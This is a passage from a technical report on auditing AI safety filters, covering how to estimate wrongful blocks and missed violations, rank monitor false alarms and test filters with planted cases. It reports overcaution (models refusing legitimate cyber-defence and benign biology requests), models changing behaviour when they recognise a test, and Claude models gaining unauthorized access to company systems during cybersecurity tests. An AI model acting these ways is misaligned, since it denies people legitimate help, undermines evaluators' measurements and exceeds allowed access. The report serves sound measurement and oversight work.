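Precision on a benchmark can differ greatly from precision on live blocks, because it depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) tests three classifiers on 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones. One classifier, DistilBERT, blocked 77.1% of the harmful prompts and 10.3% of the harmless ones, so its precision was 98.6%. The paper's conclusion that almost nothing the classifiers block is harmless holds for this test set, where nine in ten prompts are harmful. With the same error rates on the worked example's traffic, only about one block in 1,300 would be correct (calculated here).

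Conversely, a filter can be wrong in most of its blocks and still be very good at telling violating exchanges from legitimate ones. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, uses the likelihood ratio, which for a filter is recall divided by the wrongful-block rate. If 1% of cases are positive, any classifier needs a ratio of at least 99 for at least half its flags to be correct. The filter in the worked example has a ratio of about 2,060, but because only one exchange in 10,000 is violating, it would need a ratio of 9,999 for half its blocks to be correct. To raise precision above 50% at this prevalence, the operator would have to cut wrongful blocks to about a fifth of their present number without losing recall.

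### Who gets blocked

Suppose that security professionals account for 50,000 of the month's 10 million exchanges and 1,500 of the 4,145 wrongful blocks. Their wrongful-block rate is then 3%, while everyone else's is 0.027%. A security professional with 600 exchanges a month would have about 18 wrongly blocked, but another user with as many would have about a 15% chance of at least one wrongful block. The overall rate would still be 0.0415%, so the filter would meet its specification.

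OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* predicts that rerouting to an older model will affect a very small portion of traffic, and says developers and security professionals may be among those affected. Anthropic also warns of high fallback rates in cybersecurity. Both companies could truthfully report a low average rate even if their filters often affected legitimate security work.

An audit should therefore compute the rate separately by profession, language and topic. About 120 of the 400 labels from the first step would be wrongful blocks on security professionals, which is enough to put that group's rate between 2.6% and 3.4%. Small groups need extra sampling. If 1% of the blocks are in Portuguese, 400 random labels will include about four of them, so the auditor should sample more Portuguese blocks and give each one less weight in the overall estimate.

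Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) describes a similar calculation. The company measures precision for each kind of violation, multiplies it by the number of removals of that kind, and adds up the results. Each quarter it acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam but fewer than 10 million pieces of content involving violence and incitement, so a single overall precision figure would mostly reflect spam. Where a category has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of a broader one. This is reasonable for estimating a total, but it would hide an unusually high error rate in a small category.

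The denominators can be harder to get than the labels. A program can identify the language of every exchange, but few logs record a user's profession. The auditor may have to use account type, a survey, or the list of applicants for verified access instead.

The burden on each user also depends on what happens after a block. Anthropic says that a Fable 5 conversation that has switched to an Opus model stays there until the user switches back, and that it may then fall back again if the original request is still in the conversation. One misjudged message can lead to several logged blocks, or to one logged block and a long conversation with a weaker model. The audit should report how many people had at least one wrongful block, as well as the number of blocks.

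The topic of a request can greatly affect how often a model refuses legitimate use, and the effect differs between models. *BioFirewall* (2026), which proposes a screening layer for AI systems that write genomes, gave several models 100 benign biological sequences and 100 stand-ins for toxins to screen. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37 of the benign sequences, Opus 4.8 with 18, and Haiku 4.5 with none. The paper's false positive rates exclude these refusals because they cover only the sequences that a model screened. An audit that excluded unanswered requests in this way would undercount how often legitimate use is blocked.

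### Refusals in a cyber-defence competition

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) counted refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B in 2,390 real interactions from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall. They refused 43.8% of requests for system hardening (securing a computer's configuration) and 34.3% for malware analysis, but none for log analysis.

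The models also refused requests that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload" more often than other requests (30.5% against 11.2%). They refused people who mentioned their authorization more often than people who didn't (21.8% against 11.6%). When the researchers removed the mentions of authorization, the refusal rate for those requests fell to 13.7%. The paper doesn't describe rerunning the original requests as a control, so some of that fall may be chance variation in the models' answers. Requests with both features had the highest refusal rate, 50%, but this must rest on few cases, because the published percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained the listed terms (calculated here).

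The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help", which gave a refusal rate of 12.2% across 2,390 interactions. In a check of 200 responses, the search found refusals in 50% and human labelers found them in 35%, so the paper concludes that its refusal rates are upper bounds. That may not follow. A plain random sample would have contained about 12% detected refusals, so the 200 were probably half detected refusals and half other responses. If so, the search wrongly flagged about 35 of the 100 detected refusals and missed about 5 refusals in the other 100. Applied to all 2,390 interactions, these errors nearly cancel, and the corrected rate is about 12.3% (calculated here). Descriptions of what the 12.2% includes also differ. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes it as outright refusals, while the paper also counts deflections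 and answers too vague to use.

The study's refusal rates don't carry over to a deployed filter. The study tested models from 2024, and a separate classifier may block different requests. The requests also came from people under attack, who ask far more alarming questions than most users. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports a test in which a guardrail blocked harmful inputs about 85 percentage points more often than ordinary benign ones, but only about 20 points more often than benign ones chosen to be difficult.

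If an auditor can find a population whose requests are all legitimate, every block is wrongful, so the flag rate equals the wrongful-block rate and no requests need labelling. But the requests must be legitimate under the filter's specification. Campbell and colleagues count every refusal as a mistake because all the requests came from a sanctioned defensive competition. One refused request came from a student who wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. Under a policy that forbids attack tooling whatever the purpose, blocking that request would be correct.

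The models' refusals also clustered by subject, a pattern worth testing for in any filter. Of the ten requests closest in meaning to a refused request, the models had refused 32.7% on average, compared with 12.3% of the ten closest to an answered request. An auditor can group blocked exchanges by meaning and may find an affected group that nobody had thought to list.

### Ranking likely false alarms

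Reviewers who want to fix a filter need examples of its mistakes, and random sampling finds them slowly if most blocks are correct. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ranks alarms from monitors that flag dangerous behaviour by AI agents, so that reviewers first see the alarms most likely to be false. Of the 510 alarms in the main test, 239 were false.

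Their method trains on 40 agent runs that people have verified as safe and a pool of unlabelled alarms. The monitor passed all 40 safe runs, but a false alarm is a safe run that it flagged, so a model trained naively on these examples would learn to reproduce the monitor's decisions. The researchers therefore shift the safe examples towards the boundary between passed and flagged runs, and penalise an alarm less for resembling them if it could plausibly be false. They train three models this way, combine their rankings into a single model, and adjust its ranking using similarities among the alarms.

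On average, 22.67 of the 27 alarms at the top of the queue (about 5%) were false. The best of eight earlier methods of the same type found 17 false alarms, and a small language model that judged each alarm afresh found 18. Using the monitor's own scores turned up 12, no better than the 12.7 expected from random picks. In a larger set of 4,054 alarms, 638 of them false, the top 5% contained 94 false alarms, about three times as many as a random pick would.

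But the ranking doesn't estimate how many alarms are false. About 84% of the alarms at the top of the first queue were false, compared with 47% of the whole pool, so an auditor who extrapolated from the top would report about 428 false alarms instead of 239. A better ranking makes this error larger. The method also computes an internal quantity, between 1% and 2.4% in four tests, that a reader could mistake for the share of alarms that are false. Yan and colleagues state that it isn't, and the true shares in those tests ranged from 39% to 58%.

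To get a rate as well, the auditor has to sample the rest of the queue at random. In the main test, the top 104 alarms contained 65 false ones. If reviewers read all 104, then drew 100 of the remaining 406 at random and found 43 false, they would estimate 65 + 0.43 × 406, or about 240 false alarms in total, which is almost exactly right. A ranking would help less in the worked example, where 83% of blocks are wrongful, because reviewers would find plenty of mistakes in any order.

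### Appeals and complaints

Appeals give an auditor real cases, with an explanation from the person affected. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for the first half of 2026. The company publishes no such figures for blocked messages, but the same arithmetic would apply to them.

Anthropic overturned 10.6% of the bans that people appealed, but only 0.37% of all bans. If the overturned bans were mistakes, 0.37% is roughly a minimum for the share of wrongful bans, because some innocent users will give up or never learn that they can appeal. According to Anthropic, users have to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. The 10.6% would be a fair estimate only if people who appealed were typical of everyone banned, and they probably aren't. An innocent customer has good reason to appeal, while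 someone who runs hundreds of spam accounts may not bother.

Comparisons over time are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 overturned bans for the second half of 2024, which means 4.2% of appeals succeeded. By 2026 that share had risen to 10.6%. The company may have become less accurate at banning accounts, its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes, or a different kind of user may have started to appeal.

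Complaints about blocked messages have the same bias. An articulate professional group can make a filter look worse than it is, while people who write in a less common language go unheard. Users also don't complain about blocks they can't see, as with the hidden safeguard at Fable 5's launch. The auditor can measure some of this bias by checking how many of the 332 wrongful blocks in the random sample led to a complaint. If six did, users reported about 2% of wrongful blocks, and a month with 80 justified complaints would be consistent with about 4,000 wrongful blocks.

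Complaints can reveal short failures that a monthly sample misses. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in late 2025, though the company's mistake rate was otherwise steady that quarter. If wrongful blocks in the worked example doubled for one day, the monthly total would rise by about 140, which is less than the margin of error on 400 labels. A sudden rise in complaints would give the auditor a reason to sample that day's blocks separately.

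## Estimating how much violating traffic gets through

If reviewers read only the 5,000 blocked exchanges in the worked example, they will find 855 violating ones and calculate the filter's recall as 855 out of 855, or 100%. Any filter that blocked at least one violating exchange would get the same score, because the violating exchanges it missed are all in the traffic they didn't read.

### Verification bias

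Medical researchers call this error verification bias. It arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis mainly in patients who have tested positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of a cancer scan on 500 people. The scan looks abnormal in 100 people, of whom 75 have biopsies, and the biopsies find cancer in 50. It looks normal in the other 400, of whom only 40 have biopsies, and the biopsies find cancer in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

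But the 40 biopsies stand for 400 people, so the 5 cancers among them represent about 50. By the same reasoning, the 50 cancers found after an abnormal scan represent about 67. The corrected sensitivity (the medical term for recall) is 67 / 117, or 57%.

Researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

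This bias can also be milder. If reviewers in the worked example read all 550,000 exchanges that the first stage escalated, they would find 950 violating ones, of which the filter blocked 855. Recall would appear to be 90%, still higher than the true 85.5%, because 50 violating exchanges were never escalated. Using different reference standards can also cause bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that giving positive cases a better reference test than negative ones makes a test look more accurate than it is. An audit has this weakness if experts label the blocked traffic and a cheap model labels the passed traffic.

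Where violations are fairly common, auditors can estimate the share that gets through by checking a random sample of all traffic. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports that 27 of 1,000 randomly chosen posts on the social network Bluesky were unsafe, and that its moderation service had labelled only 6 of them. The service's recall was 22%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 42% (calculated here). Automated tools had applied all six labels. Human moderators mostly see posts that users report or software flags, so a review of their queue alone could easily have missed the other 21.

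### What a random sample of passed traffic can show

Violations are 270 times rarer in the worked example than in the Bluesky sample. The calculations below treat the 855 catches as known, as they would be if reviewers had labelled all 5,000 blocks. With only 400 labels, the number of catches would be uncertain by about 175 either way.

Suppose the auditor has reviewers label 10,000 passed exchanges chosen at random. On average, such a sample contains 0.145 misses, so there are three realistic outcomes:

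- An 86% chance of finding no misses, which gives an estimated recall of 100%.
- A 13% chance of finding one. It stands for about 1,000 misses in the whole of the passed traffic, so the estimated recall is 855 / 1,855, or 46%.
- A 1% chance of finding two or more, for an estimated recall of 30% or less.

None of these is close to the true recall of 85.5%. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in their cancer example, where finding 1 cancer instead of 2 among the 40 biopsies raised the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%, and finding none would raise it to 100%.

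If reviewers label 10,000 passed exchanges and find no misses, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the true miss rate at about 0.03%, or 2,990 misses in 9,995,000 passed exchanges. The auditor can then say with one-sided 95% confidence only that recall exceeds 855 / (855 + 2,990), or 22%.

A moderately larger sample would still give erratic results. The auditor would need about 69,000 labels to find one miss on average. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) calculates that a sample of that size has about a 26% chance of containing at least two misses, which would make the estimate at least twice the true number, and a 37% chance of containing none.

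To confirm a recall of at least 80%, the auditor has to show that the filter missed no more than 213 violations. The actual number was 145, so the auditor would need roughly 2.3 million labels to have an 80% chance of showing this with a one-sided confidence bound, and about 3 million with the two-sided interval in the specification. Both figures are calculated here with a Poisson approximation and no finite-population correction, which would lower them somewhat because the sample is such a large share of the traffic. At one minute per label, 2.3 million labels would take about 38,000 hours.

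### Sampling by risk score

Most exchanges that the filter passes are obviously harmless, so reading them at random wastes nearly all the reviewers' time. The filter has already scored many or all of them for risk. An auditor can use those scores to sample suspicious exchanges at a higher rate, then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling, a method called importance sampling. The correction works only if the auditor sets and records each exchange's chance of selection before drawing the sample.

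Let *yᵢ* be 1 if passed exchange *i* is violating and 0 if it isn't. The number of misses, *Y*, is the sum of all the *yᵢ*. The auditor draws one exchange at a time, and each draw selects exchange *i* with probability *pᵢ*. If the drawn exchange is a miss, it counts as 1/*pᵢ* misses, and otherwise it counts as zero. The average value of a draw is each possible value multiplied by its probability:

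Σ *pᵢ* × (*yᵢ* / *pᵢ*) = Σ *yᵢ* = *Y*

The probabilities cancel, so a single draw gives the right answer on average, whatever probabilities the auditor chose. Averaging over *m* draws gives the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, named after the statisticians who published it in 1943:

*Ŷ* = (1/*m*) × Σ (*y* / *p*), summed over the *m* draws

The scores affect only which exchanges get read and are never used as labels, so the estimate is correct on average even if the scores are poor. This holds only if every violating exchange has some chance of being selected. If the auditor gives low-scoring exchanges a selection probability of zero, any violations the filter missed among them drop out of the sum and the estimate of recall is too high, which is verification bias again.

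The scores do affect precision. The variance of the estimate is

(1/*m*) × (Σ *yᵢ*/*pᵢ* − *Y*²)

A miss with a tiny *pᵢ* adds a very large term to this sum, because the auditor will probably never draw it, but if they do, it will count as thousands of misses. If *qᵢ* is the true probability that exchange *i* is violating, the expected variance is smallest when *pᵢ* is proportional to the square root of *qᵢ*. An exchange that is 100 times as likely to be violating should therefore be 10 times as likely to enter the sample.

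In practice nobody knows *qᵢ*, and a filter's score is an unreliable guide to it. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), which uses importance sampling to test image classifiers, notes that neural networks are often badly calibrated, particularly for rare categories. A score of 0.3 may not mean that 30% of exchanges with that score are violating. This is a good reason to keep every sampling probability from falling too low.

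### Pinterest's daily measurement

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the image-sharing service Pinterest has used every day for over a year. It uses score-weighted sampling to estimate the share of each day's views that went to content violating a given policy. Content removed before anyone sees it has no views, so this share roughly measures what got through.

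Each item receives a sampling weight:

*w* = *C*^*ν* × (*s*^*γ* + *ε*)

Here *C* is the item's number of views that day and *s* is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The exponents *ν* and *γ* control how much views and risk affect the item's weight, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant *ε* gives every item some chance of selection. An item without a score gets a substitute, such as the day's median, so new content isn't left out. An item's draw probability *p* is its weight divided by the sum of all weights.

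With these settings, an item that scores 0.9 is about nine times as likely to enter the sample as an equally popular item that scores 0.1. If both turn out to violate the policy, the first counts about a ninth as much per draw. A language model labels the sampled items against the written policy, and people check a random part of its work. The estimated share of violating views is

Σ (*C* × *y* / *p*) / Σ (*C* / *p*)

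where both sums run over the sample. An auditor who counts exchanges instead of views can use the same formula with *C* = 1.

Over a year of Pinterest production data, weighting by score as well as views multiplied the share of violating items in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. Pinterest keeps the prevalence confidential, so outsiders can't tell how rare the violations were. For the same three areas, Dobi and colleagues give typical budgets of 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, which would be very expensive without a model to label the items.

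A larger *γ* concentrates the sample more on high-scoring items. Dobi and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violating, and 10,000 labels. Raising *γ* from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval about 46% narrower. Raising *γ* to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%, but at *γ* = 4 the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1. When *γ* is 4, an item scoring 0.9 is 6,561 times as likely to be sampled as one scoring 0.1, so the rare low-scoring violations that are sampled dominate the estimate.

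Pinterest monitors this danger with the Kish effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ *a*)² / Σ *a*²

where *a* is the weight that each sampled item carries in the estimate, here *C*/*p*. If 100 items carry equal weight, the effective sample size is 100. If one of them carries as much weight as the other 99 combined, it falls to about 4. In the simulation, it was 8% of the number of labels when *γ* was 2 and about 1% when *γ* was 4.

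A large effective sample size doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated risk scores less accurate, the estimates stayed correct on average, with a bias below 0.3%. But the confidence interval widened by 27% under moderate deterioration and 63% under severe, while the effective sample size hardly changed. The number of violations found fell from 1.9% of the sample to 0.8%, so Pinterest tracks that number as well.

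### The worked example in three strata

The simplest way to sample by score is to divide the passed traffic into strata and sample randomly within each, using a different rate for each stratum. Suppose 80 of the 145 misses are among the 10,000 passed exchanges with the highest scores, just below the threshold for blocking. Another 15 are among the other 535,000 exchanges that the first stage escalated and the second stage let through. The remaining 50 are among the 9.45 million that the first stage did not escalate.

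The auditor allocates 2,000 labels to the first stratum, 2,000 to the second and 8,000 to the third. The last column of the table shows what the auditor can conclude from the most likely result, with a two-sided 95% interval where violating traffic is found and a one-sided limit where none is found.

| Stratum of passed traffic | Exchanges | True misses | Labels | Expected finds | Conclusion about misses |
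|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 10,000 | 80 | 2,000 | 16 | 45 to 115 |
| Other escalated exchanges | 535,000 | 15 | 2,000 | 0.06 | At most about 800 |
| Never escalated | 9,450,000 | 50 | 8,000 | 0.04 | At most about 3,540 |

The method works well in the first stratum. Each labelled exchange represents five, so the 16 misses found give an estimate of 80, plus or minus 35. A random sample of 2,000 exchanges from all passed traffic would most likely have contained no misses.

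These 16 finds show that overall recall is probably no higher than 855 / (855 + 45), or 95%, so the auditor can reject any claim that the filter catches 99% of violating exchanges. They also show what the filter lets through just below its threshold, which may help the operator decide whether to lower it.

Whether the filter meets the 80% target depends on the other two strata, where the labels provide very little information. The auditor has about a nine in ten chance of finding no misses in either. The estimated total is then about 80 misses and the estimated recall is 91%, which is too high. If reviewers find one miss among the never-escalated exchanges, it counts as 1,181 misses in the estimate, and the estimated recall drops to 40%. The method is unbiased only because these rare, huge overestimates of misses balance the common underestimates, so the result of a single audit can still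 be far off.

If the auditor finds no violations in the 8,000 sampled never-escalated exchanges, that stratum could still contain about 3,540 misses. Even ignoring the uncertainty in the other strata, recall could be as low as 855 / (855 + 80 + 3,540), or 19%. This is slightly worse than the 22% from the plain random sample, because the auditor labeled fewer exchanges from the largest part of the traffic. Score-weighted sampling improved the estimate of misses near the threshold but did not raise the guaranteed minimum recall.

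The gain in overall precision is modest too. With 12,000 labels, the standard error of the estimated number of misses is about 350 for a plain random sample and 250 for this design. The never-escalated stratum contributes about 93% of the remaining variance. These figures, like those in the table, are this report's own calculations. The weights were very effective in Pinterest's simulation because most violations there had high scores. A safety filter, however, has already blocked the exchanges it scored highest, and some of the remaining violations got through because their scores were low.

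More labels would help only at great expense. Even if the auditor knew the exact number of misses in the first two strata, confirming 80% recall would take about 240,000 labels from the never-escalated traffic, all of them clean. That traffic actually contains 50 misses, so a sample of this size has about a 72% chance of including at least one, and the auditor would then need a larger sample.

Running a separate model grader on the never-escalated traffic could help much more. Suppose the grader flags 90% of the violating exchanges and 0.5% of the rest. Across all 9.45 million exchanges, it would flag 45 of the 50 misses, along with about 47,000 legitimate exchanges. Labelling 8,000 of the flagged exchanges would turn up seven or eight misses and give an estimate of 45, plus or minus about 29.

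This still doesn't prove that few misses remain among the 9.4 million exchanges that the grader didn't flag. Any conclusion about them depends on the 90% figure, and the grader may do much worse on violations that the filter also missed. The auditor should therefore reserve some labels for a random sample of exchanges that neither the filter nor the grader flagged. If misses are rare, the auditor is unlikely to find one this way, but the sample could reveal a large failure shared by both systems. If both had missed 20,000 violating exchanges in one month, an auditor who labeled 2,000 random exchanges would have about a 98.6% chance of finding at least one.

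Reviewers' mistakes also distort the estimate more in a weighted sample. Wrongly labelling one passed exchange in the never-escalated stratum as violating would add 1,181 misses that didn't happen, so the expert check on passed exchanges labelled violating matters most there. Similarly, when Pinterest's system raises an alert about a change in prevalence, experts check the violations that most influence the estimate before the company accepts the change as real.

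### What confirmed misses can prove

Some misses are found without sampling. A user may report a harmful reply, a security researcher may submit a successful attack, or the operator's investigators may find misuse on an account. These cases set an upper limit on recall but can't be used to estimate it, because nobody knows what share of all misses they represent.

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, make this argument for social media. The authors work at Meta, and their paper is purely theoretical. If a platform correctly removed *T* items and later confirmed *C* violations that it had left up, then

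recall ≤ *T* / (*T* + *C*)

The upper limit on recall holds no matter how few people report violations or which kinds they tend to notice, because unreported misses can only lower recall further. In the paper's example, a platform that removed a million items and confirmed 140,000 misses has a recall of at most 87.7%, even if every removal was correct.

In the worked example, 60 confirmed misses would mean that recall is at most 855 / 915, or 93%. If an audit of another month found the same 855 catches but 240 confirmed misses, recall would be at most 78%, which would contradict the operator's claim without any sampling. The operator could object that some of the 240 weren't misses, perhaps because the policy had changed by the time someone reviewed them. Agarwal and colleagues suggest stating how large such an error would have to be to overturn the finding. Here, about 11% of the confirmed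 misses would have to be mislabeled.

The catches and misses must cover the same traffic and period, and each miss should count only once. *T* must also include violations the operator stopped by any other route that the specification counts, or the limit will be too low.

A lack of reports doesn't show that little violating traffic gets through. Agarwal and colleagues argue that a category with no confirmed misses is unexamined rather than clean, and that a fall in reports isn't evidence of improvement. This probably matters even more for chatbots than for social media. Strangers offended by a harmful post may report it, but the only person who sees a chatbot's harmful reply is often the one who asked for it. Even on Pinterest, where other people can see the content, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed user reports.

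An auditor with two separate lists of misses can estimate the total from their overlap, as ecologists do with marked animals, but the estimate will probably be too low. If a grader finds 40 misses, investigators find 30, and 20 are on both lists, the formula gives 40 × 30 / 20 = 60 misses in total. This assumes that the two searches are independent and that every miss is equally easy to find. Agarwal and colleagues reject this method as a way to count wrongful removals because obvious mistakes are more likely to turn up in both an audit and an appeal. The same is probably true of misses. Flagrant violations would appear on both lists and subtle ones on neither, so the filter's recall would look too high.

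### Public conversations as a stand-in for traffic

Outsiders can't sample the traffic a filter lets through. For ordinary chat traffic, the closest substitute may be WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to their release. In June 2026 OpenAI published tests of how well WildChat predicts what happens in its own products.

The tests use deployment simulation, a method described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. The researchers cut off a real conversation after one of the user's messages and have a new model write the next reply. A model grader then checks the reply for each of a fixed list of problems, such as help with violent wrongdoing or false claims about having used a tool. The share of replies with a given problem is used to forecast how often it will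 occur once the new model is in use. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic and compare the rates.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) applied this to a random sample of roughly 100,000 WildChat conversations, with five OpenAI models and 19 categories of problem. One event in 100,000 conversations is a rate of 0.001%. By the rule of three, the true rate has to be about 0.003% for a 95% chance of seeing at least one event.

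The forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by a factor of about three on average. Across all the models, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Williams and colleagues, who tested only those three models, reported an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent traffic from OpenAI's own products.

WildChat did much worse for agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll considered six of the categories most closely connected with such work, including misrepresenting completed work and lying about tools. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat contains little agentic work, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. An auditor should be especially cautious about using it to assess a filter for coding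 agents, whose violations may emerge only after dozens of steps.

These studies measure how often a model's replies are undesirable, not how often a filter fails. Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with OpenAI's full set of safeguards, so their rates for disallowed content describe the whole deployed system. A low rate could mean that the filter works well, that the model refuses most harmful requests itself, or that few people make such requests. The rates also don't show how many violating exchanges the safeguards stopped, so they aren't enough to calculate recall.

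Even if an outsider could measure the filter's misses directly this way, a threefold error would be too large to settle the claim in the worked example. An estimate of the 145 misses could fall anywhere from about 48 to 435. With 855 catches, the estimated recall would then range from 95% down to 66%.

An outsider could instead send WildChat conversations through the live product and label the results. If one exchange in 10,000 were violating, as in the worked example, sampling one exchange from each of 100,000 conversations would yield about ten violating exchanges. Even if the filter caught all ten, the 95% confidence interval for recall would extend down to 69%. Finding those ten would also require labelling the exchanges the filter passed, with all the difficulties described above.

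Public conversations are better suited to estimating how often a filter flags traffic. Cunningham and colleagues tuned two Anthropic systems on WildChat, where the flag rates were about 1.4 and 2.6 times those in production. These errors are similar in size to OpenAI's typical errors for model behaviour.

Data from inside a company can have gaps as well. For their main tests, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who let OpenAI train on their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, the API and any conversation with an attached file. The operator in the worked example promises 80% recall across its app and API combined, so a sample with the same exclusions couldn't test that promise, however many exchanges reviewers labelled.

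Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, much as Pinterest does, but say this wouldn't be enough if a new model could do things that the old conversations never asked for. WildChat has a similar gap for deliberate misuse, because someone planning an attack would be unlikely to volunteer the conversation for publication.

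## Testing with planted cases and with adversaries

Confirming 80% recall from a random sample of passed traffic takes millions of labels, because almost none of those exchanges are violating. The auditor can instead write violating exchanges and send them through the live filter. The auditor knows the correct verdict on each planted case, so recall is the share that the filter blocks.

In the worked example, the auditor plants 300 cases and the filter blocks 256 of them, or 85.3%. The Wilson interval runs from 80.9% to 88.9%, entirely above 80%, so the result supports the operator's promise. The margin is thin, though, because with 253 blocks the lower end of the interval would have fallen below 80%. A filter with a true recall of 85.5% has about a 31% chance of blocking 253 or fewer of the 300 cases (calculated here).

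The result supports the promise only for cases like these 300. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on keeping AI systems under control, says it is very difficult to ensure that test results carry over to other settings. The auditor can partly check this by comparing the filter's scores for the planted cases it blocked with its scores for the 855 real violations it blocked. If the planted cases score much higher, they are probably too easy.

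### Writing the cases and keeping them secret

Testing with violations from the block log overstates the filter's catch rate, because the filter has already caught them and will catch nearly all of them again, while testing with known misses understates it. It is better to have subject experts write cases from the specification, and to add real violations that were discovered without the filter's help, for instance through an investigation of an account. For each case, the experts should record in advance what counts as a pass. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* calls for this, and for tests that count over-refusal as well as harm, so a planted set should also include legitimate requests.

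The 300 cases also need many authors. If 30 people wrote ten each, and results for cases by the same person had a correlation of only 0.05, the set would be only as informative as about 207 independent cases. The lower end of the interval would then be roughly 79.9% (calculated for this report), and the audit would no longer confirm the claim.

A case stops being a fair test once the filter's developers have trained on it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, then describes a second benchmark that the company built from 20 recently disclosed flaws because it was worried about contamination. An audit can itself leak planted cases into the training data if the operator logs the exchanges and someone labels them for the next round of training. After each audit, the auditor should give the operator a list of the planted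 exchanges to exclude from training, but still write new cases for the next audit. The auditor can also reuse a few old cases alongside the new ones, because a filter that does much better on the old cases has probably learned them.

OpenAI runs regression tests to make sure that jailbreaks from earlier testing still fail, but these tests don't estimate recall.

### Sending them through the live path

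The cases have to reach the filter by the same route as customers' requests, through the app and the API, on every platform that the specification covers. A direct call to the classifier would skip the routing, the thresholds and any other parts that might fail in production. The test accounts should be ordinary ones that the filter's operators can't recognise, with no staff privileges or exemptions.

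Sending all 300 cases from one account would distort the result. OpenAI applies a more conservative boundary to accounts that it assesses as higher risk, so after its first few violations the test account might face a stricter system than a typical user does. The auditor should spread the cases over many accounts and over the month, among ordinary legitimate requests. If the specification makes a separate claim about repeat offenders, the auditor should test it with separate accounts and cases.

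The cases should also look like ordinary use to the model. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic found its models sometimes recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour. If a model refuses because it has recognised a test, a filter that reads replies is tested on that refusal instead of the reply the model would give in ordinary use.

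Refusals by the model also complicate the count. Suppose the filter blocked 256 of 300 planted violating requests, and the model refused 30 of the 44 that got through. Recall is 256 out of 300, or 85%. Dropping the 30 refusals because they produced nothing harmful would raise it to 256 out of 270, or 95%. That figure is inflated because it excludes refusals only among the requests the filter passed. The model might also have refused many of the 256 blocked requests, but nobody can tell which, because the filter stopped them first. The parties should agree beforehand to count each case as a violating request whatever the model replies, and report the 14 harmful replies separately.

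### Avoiding harm and contaminated logs

A planted case that gets past the filter may produce a dangerous answer. The experts should write requests that the policy clearly forbids but that add no hazardous detail, and only the people grading the replies should be able to read them. The operator's investigators may also need a way to check whether a suspicious account belongs to the auditor before they report it to the police.

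Agents are riskier to test because they can act. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic has since tightened its test environments and, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, paused many evaluations that give models internet access. An auditor who plants cases for an agent should give it only dummy accounts and targets, and verify that it is isolated before the first run.

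The planted cases also distort the operator's statistics. If they were left in the worked example's logs, they would raise the number of violating exchanges from 1,000 to 1,300 and the filter's apparent precision from 17.1% to 21.1%. The auditor has to remove them before calculating any rate for real traffic.

### Weighting the cases towards real traffic

An overall recall of 85.3% depends on how many cases of each type the auditor chose to plant. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers an open-weight language model, uses 100 conversations for each category of harm, 60 single-turn and 40 multi-turn. About half of all the conversations are adversarial. This mix is sensible for comparing models, but an unweighted average over it reflects performance on traffic in which every kind of harm is equally common and about half the conversations are attacks.

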